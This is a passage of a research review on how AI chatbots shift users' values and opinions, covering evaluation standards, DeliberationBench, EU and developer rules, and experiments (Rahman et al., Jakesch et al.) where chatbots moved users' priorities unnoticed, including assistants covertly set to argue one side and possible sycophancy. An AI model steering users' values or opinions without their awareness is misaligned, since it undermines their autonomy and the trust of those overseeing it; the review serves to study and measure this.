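Letting the new values decide is worse, because any change that makes the person approve of it counts as a success. By this standard, converting Bob is the best thing the system can do, even if it can act only once. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual way of training chatbots resembles this standard, because human raters compare replies after reading them, when the replies may already have influenced the raters.

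The evaluator could instead use the values the person would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence by that comparison:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … given the system) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … given that the system does nothing)

A system influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she passes through over time. This definition formalizes the counterfactual baseline and is suited to showing that influence occurred. But a good tutor and a cult recruiter both influence people in this sense. And if an evaluator uses the values she would have had anyway as the standard, an AI system gets no credit for helping her arrive at better ones.

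Their most cautious proposal accepts a way of acting only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, in every cognitive state they could reach. Help with spelling would usually pass. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Many useful conversations about how to live would also fail, because people often judge a change in their priorities differently by their old priorities than by their new ones.

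Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their analysis already assumes that we know exactly how the person would evaluate everything in every state of mind, so better questionnaires would not remove the problem. It might help to know which values the person wants to have, but their model can't directly express such wishes, like the unwilling addict's wish not to act on his craving.

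### Advisers that must choose which values to serve

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) imagines a personalised AI adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. He calls the difficulty that arises when her idea of who she wants to be changes the Anchoring Problem. Each time it answered, the adviser would have to choose whether to "drop anchor" and preserve the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she values now.

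One of Lang's examples is a user who asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. Suppose she has been trying to be a vegetarian and has eaten meat three times this month. She may be failing to live up to a value she still holds, or she may have stopped holding it. An adviser that sticks to her earlier values will nag her if she has stopped holding this one, and an adviser that adapts to her recent behaviour will abandon her if she still holds it. Her picture of her ideal self may not settle the matter either. Lang observes that such pictures are often incomplete, romanticised or contradictory.

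Lang's solution is "co-reasoning". The adviser should point out mismatches between what the user says she values, what she hopes to value and what she does, and leave the decision to her. It should also ask for a radical justification, such as a transformative experience, before it accepts a radical change of direction. If a user's stated priorities shift during a conversation, an evaluator can check the transcript to see whether the system mentioned the shift or built its next answer on it without comment.

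That check would miss some changes in aims. The system chooses which mismatches to point out, and a rule that requires strong reasons for large changes will allow a series of small ones. Lang himself observes that values can shift so gradually that people notice only when an event or conflict draws their attention to the change.

He also borrows the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice the options are on a par, and more information wouldn't make one of them better, so the person has to commit herself to one. If a choice between a career and a partner is hard in this sense, the person's old values don't determine an answer, so the adviser can't have led her away from one. A slight change of emphasis might then decide the matter, and an evaluator would have no correct answer to compare her decision with.

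### What a person would endorse with more information and time

An evaluator could also ask what the person would think under better conditions. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes "semi-ideal" conditions, in which a person has been presented with all the publicly available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. He doesn't assume that she reasons well. For Tarsney, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse in them.

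Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely and would endorse an estimate of 70% after full inquiry. A message that moves her estimate to 40% or 95% is deceptive, even if every statement in it is true, because it leaves her further from 70% than she was before.

Tarsney's test requires neither intent nor secrecy, so it can apply to software and to openly persuasive advertising. It also doesn't require evaluators to judge what is good for people. If they instead measured a system by whether its users ended up living well, the system could exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get them to exercise and still pass. Tarsney thinks we should not accept such paternalism from AI, because it would in effect promote the values of developers or regulators.

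He defines the test for beliefs and choices, and it works best where information can settle the question. An evaluator could extend it to aims by asking which weights a person would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Suppose people who haven't talked to the system give career a weight of 0.40 against family, and would endorse 0.50 after a month of reading and thought. A conversation that moves them to 0.55 passes because it brings them closer to 0.50, while one that moves them to 0.65 fails. But people moved to 0.65 might still endorse that weight after a month of reflection, because semi-ideal conditions remove ignorance and haste but may not remove the conversation's effect.

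The evaluator could avoid this by taking the reflective weights only from a randomly chosen group that never used the system. This is a sensible fix, but if the conversation gave people a good reason to care more about their careers, one they would not otherwise have found, the evaluator would count its effect against the system.

Reflection on aims may also have no stable result. Facts about rents don't determine how much closeness to a partner matters, so the weight a person gives each aim after reflection might depend on which book she read first. An evaluator could test this by giving several groups the same material in different orders. If the groups ended up with very different weights, the evaluator would have no single set of weights to use as a standard.

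In Tarsney's ideal evaluation, researchers would record what people believed or chose before and after reading the system's output, and what they endorsed after something close to semi-ideal inquiry. He considered this unrealistic at scale, even for beliefs and choices, because evaluating a single model would take thousands of hours of human work and developers can easily produce many variants of each model. He proposed building "defensive" AI systems to do most of the checking. Those systems would mainly supply missing context, which helps less when a conversation has shifted someone's priorities without leaving out any facts.

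### Whether the person could steer the change

The standards so far compare one set of values with another. An evaluator could instead look at how the change happened. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on the problem of legitimate value change. One way to define legitimacy is by the person's part in the process. On this view, a change is illegitimate if something prevented the person from determining its direction and correcting its course, or made doing so much harder.

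Someone who starts going to concerts because she hopes to learn to love opera is trying to change her values. She can't yet fully appreciate what she is aiming for, but she chose to try, can judge how it is going, and can stop. None of this is true of a viewer whose tastes narrow because a video service orders its suggestions to hold her attention. Both might end up with new tastes that they approve of, so an evaluator could tell the cases apart by examining how their values changed, but not by comparing their old and new values.

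This standard also covers a harm that an evaluator would miss by treating stable before-and-after scores as proof of safety. If an AI assistant learns that a man likes burgers and then suggests only burgers, his tastes stay the same and a questionnaire shows no change, but he loses chances to discover that he likes something else. An assistant that always gave career advice in terms of a user's current ambitions could similarly keep her from developing new ones.

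The standard depends heavily on detection when it is applied to a change of aims, because a person can hardly correct a change she hasn't noticed. It is more reasonable to require that she could have noticed and resisted the change if she had paid attention than to require that she did notice it, which would make most of the influence of friends, teachers and novels illegitimate. An evaluator might check whether the system answered honestly when asked about its emphasis, whether it offered alternatives, and whether the user could easily consult other people. But these are matters of degree, and the standard doesn't specify how much obstruction is too much.

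### Whether there is a line to find

All these proposals assume that a careful definition could distinguish counsel from manipulation, but there are reasons to doubt this. When people call an influence manipulative, they often mean that the resulting action came from someone else's will instead of the person's own. But a person's will also has causes, such as her upbringing, her friends and hunger. The better an observer can predict how each remark will affect her, the less clear it is which of her decisions are purely hers.

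The words also carry approval and disapproval. When a speaker changes what people want, those who like the result are likely to call the speaker inspiring, and those who don't are likely to say manipulative. If people choose the label based on whether they like the result, an evaluator can't use it as evidence that the influence was good or bad.

An evaluator could try to avoid the problem by requiring a system to provide relevant information without aiming for any particular effect on what the person wants. This standard fits common intuitions about fair advice, but it is difficult to apply. A good teacher cares whether her pupil understands, and tries different explanations until he does. Since understanding something often changes what a person wants, a system that was indifferent to the outcome might also explain things poorly.

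Evaluators may not need a general theory of whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. A panel of sensible judges could probably agree that Bob's conversion was bad and that a good tutor's influence was fine, even without a definition that covered every case in between. The precision an evaluator needs depends on how she will use the result. A rough test can be good enough to flag a system for closer study. But if a developer trained a system to pass the test, the system might learn to exploit the cases the test gets wrong, and over years it might also change the norms the judges rely on.

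### Deliberative polls as a procedural standard

When people can't agree on which opinions are correct, they may still agree on a fair way of forming them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies this idea to AI influence, using a standard based on deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens on a set of proposals, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question competing experts. They then survey the participants again. By this standard, an AI conversation should move people's views in roughly the same direction as such a poll does.

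The researchers used four US polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. From these they took 65 proposals on 12 topics, such as taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 US adults online and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters were assigned to discuss their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and the researchers had asked the models only to act as discussion partners, not to persuade.

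About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general policy questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so they include the random variation that appears whenever people answer a question twice.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after AI conversations with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the general policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The researchers found no evidence of an association among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the match seems to have come from discussing the topic, not from chatting with an AI system and answering the questions again. The models had similar effects on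 opinion, although participants differed a good deal in how accurate, compelling and enjoyable they found them.

The polls had also brought people's opinions closer together, but the AI conversations did not. On the general policy questions, the standard deviation of participants' answers, a measure of their spread, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by 0.11 after the conversations. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and changed by a statistically insignificant 0.03 after the conversations. The rise in spread was significant on its own, but not when compared with the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the policy discussions may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have prevented convergence, but they did not test this.

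Two processes can shift the average rating equally while affecting people quite differently. Suppose two people rate a proposal at 8 and two others rate it at 2. If a poll raises both 2s to 3, the average rises by half a point and the sides move closer. If a chatbot raises both 8s to 9, the average rises by the same amount but the sides move apart. A benchmark that compared only averages would score the chatbot as a perfect match for the poll, so the researchers' separate measure of spread is important to the design.

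In their summary, Kroner Dale and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls. They treat a zero or negative association as a reason for concern, but they don't consider a perfect one ideal. A model could move people in the same direction as a poll by giving faulty or one-sided arguments. It could also depart from a poll for a good reason, such as supplying information that the organisers left out. Another random sample of citizens might also have reached somewhat different views after deliberating.

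Even so, the study makes part of Tarsney's ideal evaluation practical. The most demanding step is finding out what people think after long, informed inquiry, and the polls had already measured this. But they give only a group average, not what any particular participant would have endorsed.

### What a version for values would need

DeliberationBench measures support for concrete policy proposals. Someone could come to support a carbon tax because she learned how it works, without changing how much she values nature or prosperity. To extend the method to values, researchers would first need polls in which people complete a values questionnaire before and after deliberating about conflicts between values. The questions would have to include trade-offs as well as single ratings, and cover what participants take words like "loyalty" to mean.

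The organisers would also need content for the briefing materials. Experts can explain how ranked-choice voting works, but nobody has comparable expertise in how much a career should matter. The organisers might invite people who had made different choices to describe how their lives turned out, but the selection of speakers could easily determine the result.

A more basic problem is that good deliberation might leave average values almost unchanged. The benchmark works because the polls shifted support for different proposals by different amounts, so the researchers can check whether the AI results follow the same pattern. If deliberation barely changed any value, an association between the two sets of results would mean little. The researchers would instead have to ask whether AI conversations changed values more than deliberation did, and decide how much change was acceptable.

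Convergence would also be harder to interpret. Many people welcome opponents on tax policy moving closer together, but it's much less obvious that people ought to become more alike in how they rank family, faith and ambition. A chatbot that drew all its users towards the same priorities might look "depolarising" on a values benchmark even though many of those users would object to the change.

To separate lasting changes from temporary ones, a values version would also need follow-up surveys weeks later and questions about situations that didn't come up in the conversation.

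### What the law and the developers' rules cover

Hewitt and colleagues mention Article 5 of the EU AI Act as one reason for developers to care about manipulation. As adopted in 2024, the article prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if two further conditions are met. First, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Second, it must thereby cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

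These conditions fit a concrete choice much better than a change of aims. The article's counterfactual test compares decisions. A regulator could apply it to a scam that empties someone's savings. If a system had gradually led a user to care more about her career, the regulator would have to identify a particular decision, show that she would have decided differently without that influence, and show significant harm. She might also have been fully informed about every option when she decided. A change of aims that affected a hundred small decisions, none of them very harmful, would probably fall outside the article.

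Developers' own rules can cover more because they govern how a model behaves, whatever the result. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, OpenAI told the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. It counted psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts, selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. The rule therefore covers influence that contains no false statement, such as the selective emphasis that might sway the woman with the job offer. But because the rule refers to an agenda, it may not apply to a system that emphasizes careers only because the text it learned from does.

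Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, limits Claude to legitimate means of influence such as evidence and sound argument. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Under its disclosure test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

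### Can disclosure catch what nobody intended?

A disclosure test works well when somebody has a plan they could disclose. A salesman who invents a deadline to hurry a customer would not want to explain what he was doing, and his reluctance is a good sign that he shouldn't do it. An AI system instructed to promote a product could apply the same test to its own replies.

The test is much weaker when the influence comes from habits of emphasis that neither the system nor its developer has identified. A model that was steering the user towards her career could deny it without concealing anything, so the test would find no reluctance to reveal the influence. Klenk argues that such emergent, unintended manipulation may be an even greater threat than people using generative AI to manipulate on purpose. If he is right, the test would miss the larger part of the problem.

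Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig's position paper *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) describes this ordinary kind of influence. It argues that deception in chatbots increasingly lies in default settings, automated suggestions and the conversation itself, where users find it easy to live with and even take part in it. It suggests adding friction, for example through tools that help users notice and interrupt the influence. A developer could disclose a chatbot's friendly tone, or its habit of ending every answer with a plan of action, without embarrassment, and users might still not realise how it affected their priorities.

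Tarsney's proposals for "extreme transparency" would help in some cases. He proposes that AI-generated content carry a record of the model that produced it, the prompt and the full unedited output. An evaluator could then see whether anyone had instructed the system to persuade. If nobody had, the prompt would show nothing wrong, and she would have to compare many conversations to find a consistent tilt in the system's responses.

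Disclosure could still be useful if it reported measured effects instead of intentions. A developer might tell users that people who discuss job offers with its model give more weight to career afterwards, on average, than people who don't. Such a notice could cover unplanned influence, and users who read it before a conversation could judge that influence by the values they held at the time. To write the notice, the developer would need experiments that measure people's values before and after they talk to the model.

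## Experiments that measure values before and after a conversation

Rahman and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. Nobody had told the AI systems to persuade anyone or favour any value, so a consistent shift in people's values would be unplanned influence, which a disclosure test can miss.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 200 US adults online and randomly assigned 50 each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group. Everyone completed three rounds in one session, which typically took about half an hour. In each round, participants read about a stranger's dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. Only the second round involved AI, so the first questionnaire recorded a starting point, the second came shortly after the conversation, and the third came after another dilemma that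 participants handled alone.

The three dilemmas came from Reddit posts. One was the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law to preserve the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who provided most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability had signed a lease on a home two hours away while the family's finances were getting worse. The researchers chose posts in which a sensible adviser could favour either side, and varied the order so that each dilemma appeared in every round.

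The researchers told each AI system to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The instructions named no values. Participants could move on after sending five messages or when ten minutes ran out. The control group saw the same screen, but instead of talking to an AI system they read a text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

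### The personal-focus score

People who answer the same questions three times in half an hour may repeat their earlier answers. To avoid this, the researchers split Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire into three sets of 19, each with one item for each of his 19 values, and gave participants a different set in each round. In a pilot study with 100 people, scores on a single set correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores on the full questionnaire.

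The sets were not perfectly interchangeable. Average scores for openness to change and for self-enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points between sets, although nothing had happened to the people answering. Rahman and colleagues rotated the sets and adjusted for them, so these differences shouldn't distort comparisons between groups. But they would distort an estimate of how much a single person had changed.

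The main outcome was a personal-focus score, which compares the personal half of Schwartz's circle with the social half:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each value group's score is the average of its items, and its multiplier is the number of items in the group. Suppose the woman with the job offer averages 4.0 for openness, 4.0 for self-enhancement, 4.2 for conservation and 4.6 for self-transcendence, on a scale from 1 to 6. Her personal average is 4.0 and her social average is 4.4, so her score is −0.4. After a conversation, she rates each of the three self-enhancement items one step higher and the rest the same. Her personal average rises to 31/7, or 4.43, and her score rises to 0.03, a shift of 0.43.

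Subtracting her average rating from every score, as Schwartz recommends, would not change this result, because it lowers both halves equally, but it would affect the separate scores for the four value groups.

The researchers then subtracted the control group's average change. If that group had moved by 0.10, a shift of 0.43 would count as an effect of 0.33.

### What changed after the conversation

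All four groups started slightly on the social side. After the conversation, the three AI groups had crossed to the personal side:

| AI system | Shift towards personal focus, relative to control | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.020 |

The effect size is the shift divided by 0.84, the standard deviation of participants' scores at the start. If those scores were roughly bell-shaped, a shift of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to above 64% to 70% of it.

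Most of the change was in self-enhancement, whose score rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Self-transcendence fell in relative terms, but participants' raw ratings of it changed little (−0.01 to −0.20). They gave more importance to success and power without reporting a comparable loss of concern for other people. However, the self-enhancement score in each round is based on only three items, so it depends a good deal on how participants understood those descriptions.

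The three systems had similar effects, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues compared all three with the same control group of 50 people, so the results are not three independent confirmations. If that group happened to score low in the second round, all three estimates would be too large. A low control score is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the AI groups' own scores rose after the conversation and then fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the next round.

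### What was left one task later

By the third questionnaire, the differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The last round typically took about six minutes, so the effect faded quickly.

The AI groups did not fully return to their starting point. About a third of the narrowing of the gap between them and the control group came from the control group, which moved 0.11 points towards personal focus between the second and third rounds. Without a control group, an evaluator would have found people somewhat more personally focused at the end of the session than at the beginning, and might have reported a lasting effect of the AI conversation.

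Working through three dilemmas about personal and social interests may be enough to cause that drift, but the AI-written text that the control group read may have contributed. The study may also have missed a small remaining effect, because with 50 people in each group it could reliably detect only differences between two groups of about 0.37 points or more.

In the third round, people who had talked to an AI system had become more alike, compared with the control group, in how sharply they separated important values from unimportant ones. The difference amounted to 39% of the initial spread on that measure, partly because the control group had become more varied. Participants showed no sign of having become more alike in which values they put first. The difference in spread held up under several definitions of spread, but it is hard to interpret and needs replication before anyone treats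 it as an after-effect of the conversation.

The advice participants wrote also shared more words and meaning with the AI replies they had received than with replies from another participant's conversation with the same system about the same dilemma. Participants rarely copied phrases, and people who used the same system did not write noticeably similar advice, probably because each had asked different questions. An evaluator who checked only whether the AI made people's advice more alike would therefore have found no effect.

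Rahman and colleagues did not score what the advice recommended, so their experiment can't show whether people who moved towards personal focus were more likely to tell the stranger to take the job. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured choices instead. Its 336 participants decided whether to alter US defence spending, and chatbots that framed the issue in terms of particular values changed their decisions. A changed choice doesn't show that a person's values changed, but an experiment that measured both values and choices in the same people could test how far changes in one follow changes in the other.

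### Whether participants could tell

The researchers told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI systems, and revealed its real aim only at the end. After the second questionnaire, participants rated the AI on seven measures: the quality of its response, whether it had behaved rightly, whether they would use it again, how likeable and intelligent it seemed, and how much they trusted its performance and its morals.

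Participants gave favourable ratings, but the ratings didn't reliably predict whose priorities had shifted. Together they explained 7.5% of the variation in people's shifts, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The control group rated the fixed text almost as highly as the others rated their conversations. A developer who monitored only user satisfaction would not have known that one group's priorities were shifting more than the other's.

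But none of the seven measures included a question about whether participants' values had changed, and Rahman and colleagues don't report asking one elsewhere. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether users notice such changes. The woman with the job offer might think highly of the assistant while knowing that it had made her more ambitious, or dislike it without having noticed any change.

Even the lack of a link between people's ratings of the AI and their shifts in values is weak evidence, because each shift is the difference between a person's scores on two different sets of 19 items, and both scores contain error. If the people who shifted most did rate the AI differently, that error would partly hide the difference.

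Psychologists have asked people directly whether their values have changed. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, some participants rated ten values as they held them today and as they remembered holding them ten years earlier. They also rated how much they thought their values had changed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers could put a similar question to people who had just talked to an AI system and to a control group. If 30% of the first group and 28% of the second said that their priorities had changed, the answers would be weak evidence of AI influence. Participants would also have to say how their priorities had changed and what they thought had caused the change.

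Such a question would be hard to time. Asking it straight after the conversation would draw attention to values and could affect the next questionnaire. If the researchers waited until the end of the session, participants would have to recall an earlier state of mind.

An outside evaluator did better in this experiment, but only by making the right comparison at the right time. If the researchers had given the questionnaire only before the conversation and after the last dilemma, they would have found no difference between the groups.

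### Why the shift went towards personal focus

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction comes from the models' leanings. Earlier audits found that commercial language models tend to express the priorities of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which give more weight to autonomy and achievement. This would explain why systems from three companies had similar effects. But the researchers did not test this explanation. They did not compare models with different values, and they report no measure of how much the replies discussed each side of a dilemma.

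Participants who talked to an AI system also spent longer on the second round, typically 12 to 14 minutes compared with 9 minutes in the control group, and they had to write messages as well as read. Thinking actively about someone's prospects for a few more minutes might lead people to rate success as more important even without an AI. The length of the AI's replies did not predict the shift, so the shift doesn't seem to depend just on how much AI text people read. A comparison group that spent the same time writing private notes would help to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the extra time and writing.

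The choice of dilemmas could also matter. All three are about one person's prospects and the claims of a partner or family, and a discussion of what that person should do may dwell on his or her interests. If the partner described the job offer instead, the shift might be smaller or go the other way. The results might also differ if participants were not advising strangers. Someone deciding about her own career might talk longer and disclose more, but she would have more at stake and might hold on to her priorities more firmly. The experiment cannot show which tendency is stronger.

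Nobody appears to have replicated the study yet. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their research questions and outcome measures in advance, and its main result held up under several checks, including adjustment for where participants started. However, it tested only Americans, using one set of instructions and particular versions of three AI systems.

### Experiments that changed values on purpose

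Psychologists have changed people's reported values in experiments without chatbots. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments published between 1998 and 2019. Most found that the importance of the targeted values changed, and the reported effect sizes were typically small to medium.

The methods varied a great deal. In one experiment by Gregory Maio and colleagues, participants ranked their values and then saw an invented ranking that supposedly came from their peers. They read a short essay in favour of the target values and wrote about why their peers might hold them in esteem. The target values rose and the opposing values fell, as Schwartz's circle predicts. Other researchers used pictures, films or reminders of death. A few of these results give a rough sense of scale:

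| What participants did | What changed | Effect size soon after (d) | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI "thinking partner" for up to ten minutes | More personal focus | 0.37 to 0.51 | No detectable difference one task later |
| Looked at ten pictures of Western culture | More personal focus | 0.40 | None |
| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | More concern for all people and nature; less conservation | 0.40 and 0.53 | None |
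| Did a 30-minute exercise on helping others | More concern for others | 0.53 | 0.43 after four weeks |

These figures are roughly comparable at best, because the experiments used different questionnaires and comparison groups. Still, the figure for the AI conversation is in the same range as those for tasks that researchers designed to change values. Rahman and colleagues find this striking because their instructions did not specify a value or a direction of change.

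The picture experiment makes the AI result less surprising. Shengquan Ye and Ting Kin Ng showed 179 students in China pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. As Russo and colleagues describe it, the Western pictures increased personal focus and the Chinese ones increased social focus. The pictures contained no argument for a value, or even the name of one, so a few cultural cues may be enough to change the values people report. The AI result differs mainly in that no experimenter had chosen which values people should move toward.

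The earlier research also has weaknesses. Most participants were undergraduates, samples ranged from 4 to 276 people, and seven experiments measured values only afterwards. Russo and colleagues warn that failed experiments may have gone unpublished, which would make values look easier to change than they are. Four of the 25 experiments drew on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with thoughts of their own death by turning to things that will outlast them. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports a series of failed attempts to replicate the effects of reminding people of death, so the evidence from those four experiments is less secure than it once seemed.

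### How one exercise lasted four weeks

In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) used the 30-minute exercise to try to strengthen benevolence, the motivation to help and care for others. Participants read evidence about the benefits of focusing on other people and marked which helpful acts on a list they had done. They then wrote about a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. A control group did similar exercises about personality.

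Across three experiments with 142 undergraduates, Arieli and colleagues found that participants came to value benevolence more and were more willing to volunteer. In the last experiment, the effect was still present after four weeks, but only 58 students took part, half of them in the control group. The 0.53 and 0.43 in the table come from different experiments with different people, so the difference between them does not show how fast the effect declined.

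The exercise asked much more of people than a talk about a stranger's dilemma, because they looked for examples in their own lives and argued for the value in their own words. A conversation with an AI could include the same steps. For example, the woman with the job offer might ask a system to help her list her achievements and then to draft a message explaining to her partner why her career matters. This would be close to the exercise, with ambition in place of benevolence. It is unknown whether it would change her values for a month.

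Benevolence may also be unusually easy to change. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* presents evidence that the values people consider highly important tend to be more stable, but that benevolence doesn't follow this pattern. An exercise that changes benevolence might therefore fail to change another value that people consider equally important. The pattern may also explain the direction of the AI result. Participants started on the social side, so the conversations raised values that had mattered less to them on average, and these may have been the easiest to change.

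### Temporary activation or lasting change

Russo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of value change that can look identical on a questionnaire. In temporary change, something in the situation brings to mind values that a person associates with it, and she rates them higher if asked straight away. Long-term change requires her to form a new way of organising her values, which then affects how she sees later events. A single event can start long-term change, but gradual, repeated experience is more likely to.

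*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* distinguishes "value traits", a person's underlying priorities, from "value states", the priorities active in a given situation. Schwartz's questionnaire is meant to measure traits, but people fill it in while they are in a particular state. After discussing a promotion for ten minutes, a person may rate ambitious people as more like her than she would have before.

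The quick fading in the Value Compass experiment fits temporary activation best, but its cause is less clear. The influence may have weakened with time, or the last dilemma may have displaced it by raising other concerns. Researchers could test which happened by having some participants wait six minutes without a new dilemma before filling in the last questionnaire. If their scores stayed high, the shift might last as long as a person kept thinking about the same decision, which in real life can be weeks.

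In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that shifts in people's judgments of specific acts persisted for two weeks, but they had instructed their chatbot to push those judgments in a set direction.

There is little evidence on long-term value change, even without AI. In an experiment by the psychologist Hirose, participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Many values became more important to them immediately afterwards, but after three months only environmental protection, social justice and social order were still above their earlier level. In their review, Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese politics at the time may have reinforced some of these. The largest effects they reviewed came from four people who lived in a sealed habitat for 180 days as part of a space simulation.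 Russo and colleagues infer that sustained exposure matters for strong changes. This is plausible, but the study had no control group, and living in isolation with three colleagues is very different from using a chatbot daily.

The most important gap is therefore evidence on repeated AI use. Longer studies exist, but those closest to this question measured something else. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked people's perceptions of a chatbot over four weeks. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted casually with a system for several weeks and then judged how well it had inferred their values. Rahman and colleagues also point out that a value profile taken from a conversation may partly reflect priorities that the conversation itself made more prominent.

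A useful long-term study would randomly assign people to spend several months either using an AI system for personal decisions or going without one. It would measure their values on days when they had not recently talked to the system, so that any temporary activation had time to fade. A difference between the groups on those days would suggest that the shifts had accumulated. It would be hard to persuade the comparison group to avoid AI, and some of its members would already have used it for years.

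Even shifts in values that fade within an hour could matter a good deal if the woman consults the system before every important decision and then decides at once. A questionnaire on another day would show the values she has always had, but she would have chosen her job, her home and how often she sees her partner based on the priorities she held during those conversations.

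## Experiments on specific opinions and choices, and how the two levels compare

The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured faded within one task, and they don't report asking participants whether they had noticed it. Some researchers who studied narrower targets, such as an opinion about social media or a choice between four products, did ask. If people usually notice influence on concrete matters, then their general aims are especially vulnerable to unnoticed influence, as the argument from deliberation suggests, but if they miss both, the two levels must differ in some other way.

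### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 US adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote without help. The rest had an assistant, run on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue to half of these people that social media is good for society, and to the other half that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

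People who wrote with the favourable version of the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical version had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, because people who finished fastest followed the assistant most. But people who spent four to six minutes on the post also moved towards the assistant's view, and participants on average wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

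Their opinions changed too. In a survey after the task, 35% of the control group said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount the other way (d = 0.19). The survey took place in the same session, so the study didn't measure how long the change lasted.

When Jakesch and colleagues also asked people about the assistant, 10% of those who already shared its view said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. About 34% of those who agreed with the assistant and 20% of those who disagreed said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. These answers suggest that people notice a slant more readily when it goes against their own view, but they don't show who was right about whether the assistant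 had influenced them.

At the end of the experiment, participants reported what they had thought about social media before the task. Jakesch and colleagues had assigned people to groups at random, so these earlier opinions should have been about the same in every group. But the assistant shifted the reports by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers treat this as a flaw in their measure of earlier opinion. It may also mean that people revised their memory of their earlier views to fit their current ones. If so, someone who compared her present view with her remembered one would see only part of the change.

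Williams-Ceci and colleagues later extended this design to more contested questions, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. They first circulated the work as *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, then published it in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The questions included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Rahman and colleagues, who cite the study, note that most participants were unaware of the influence, and that the assistant's suggestions moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text.

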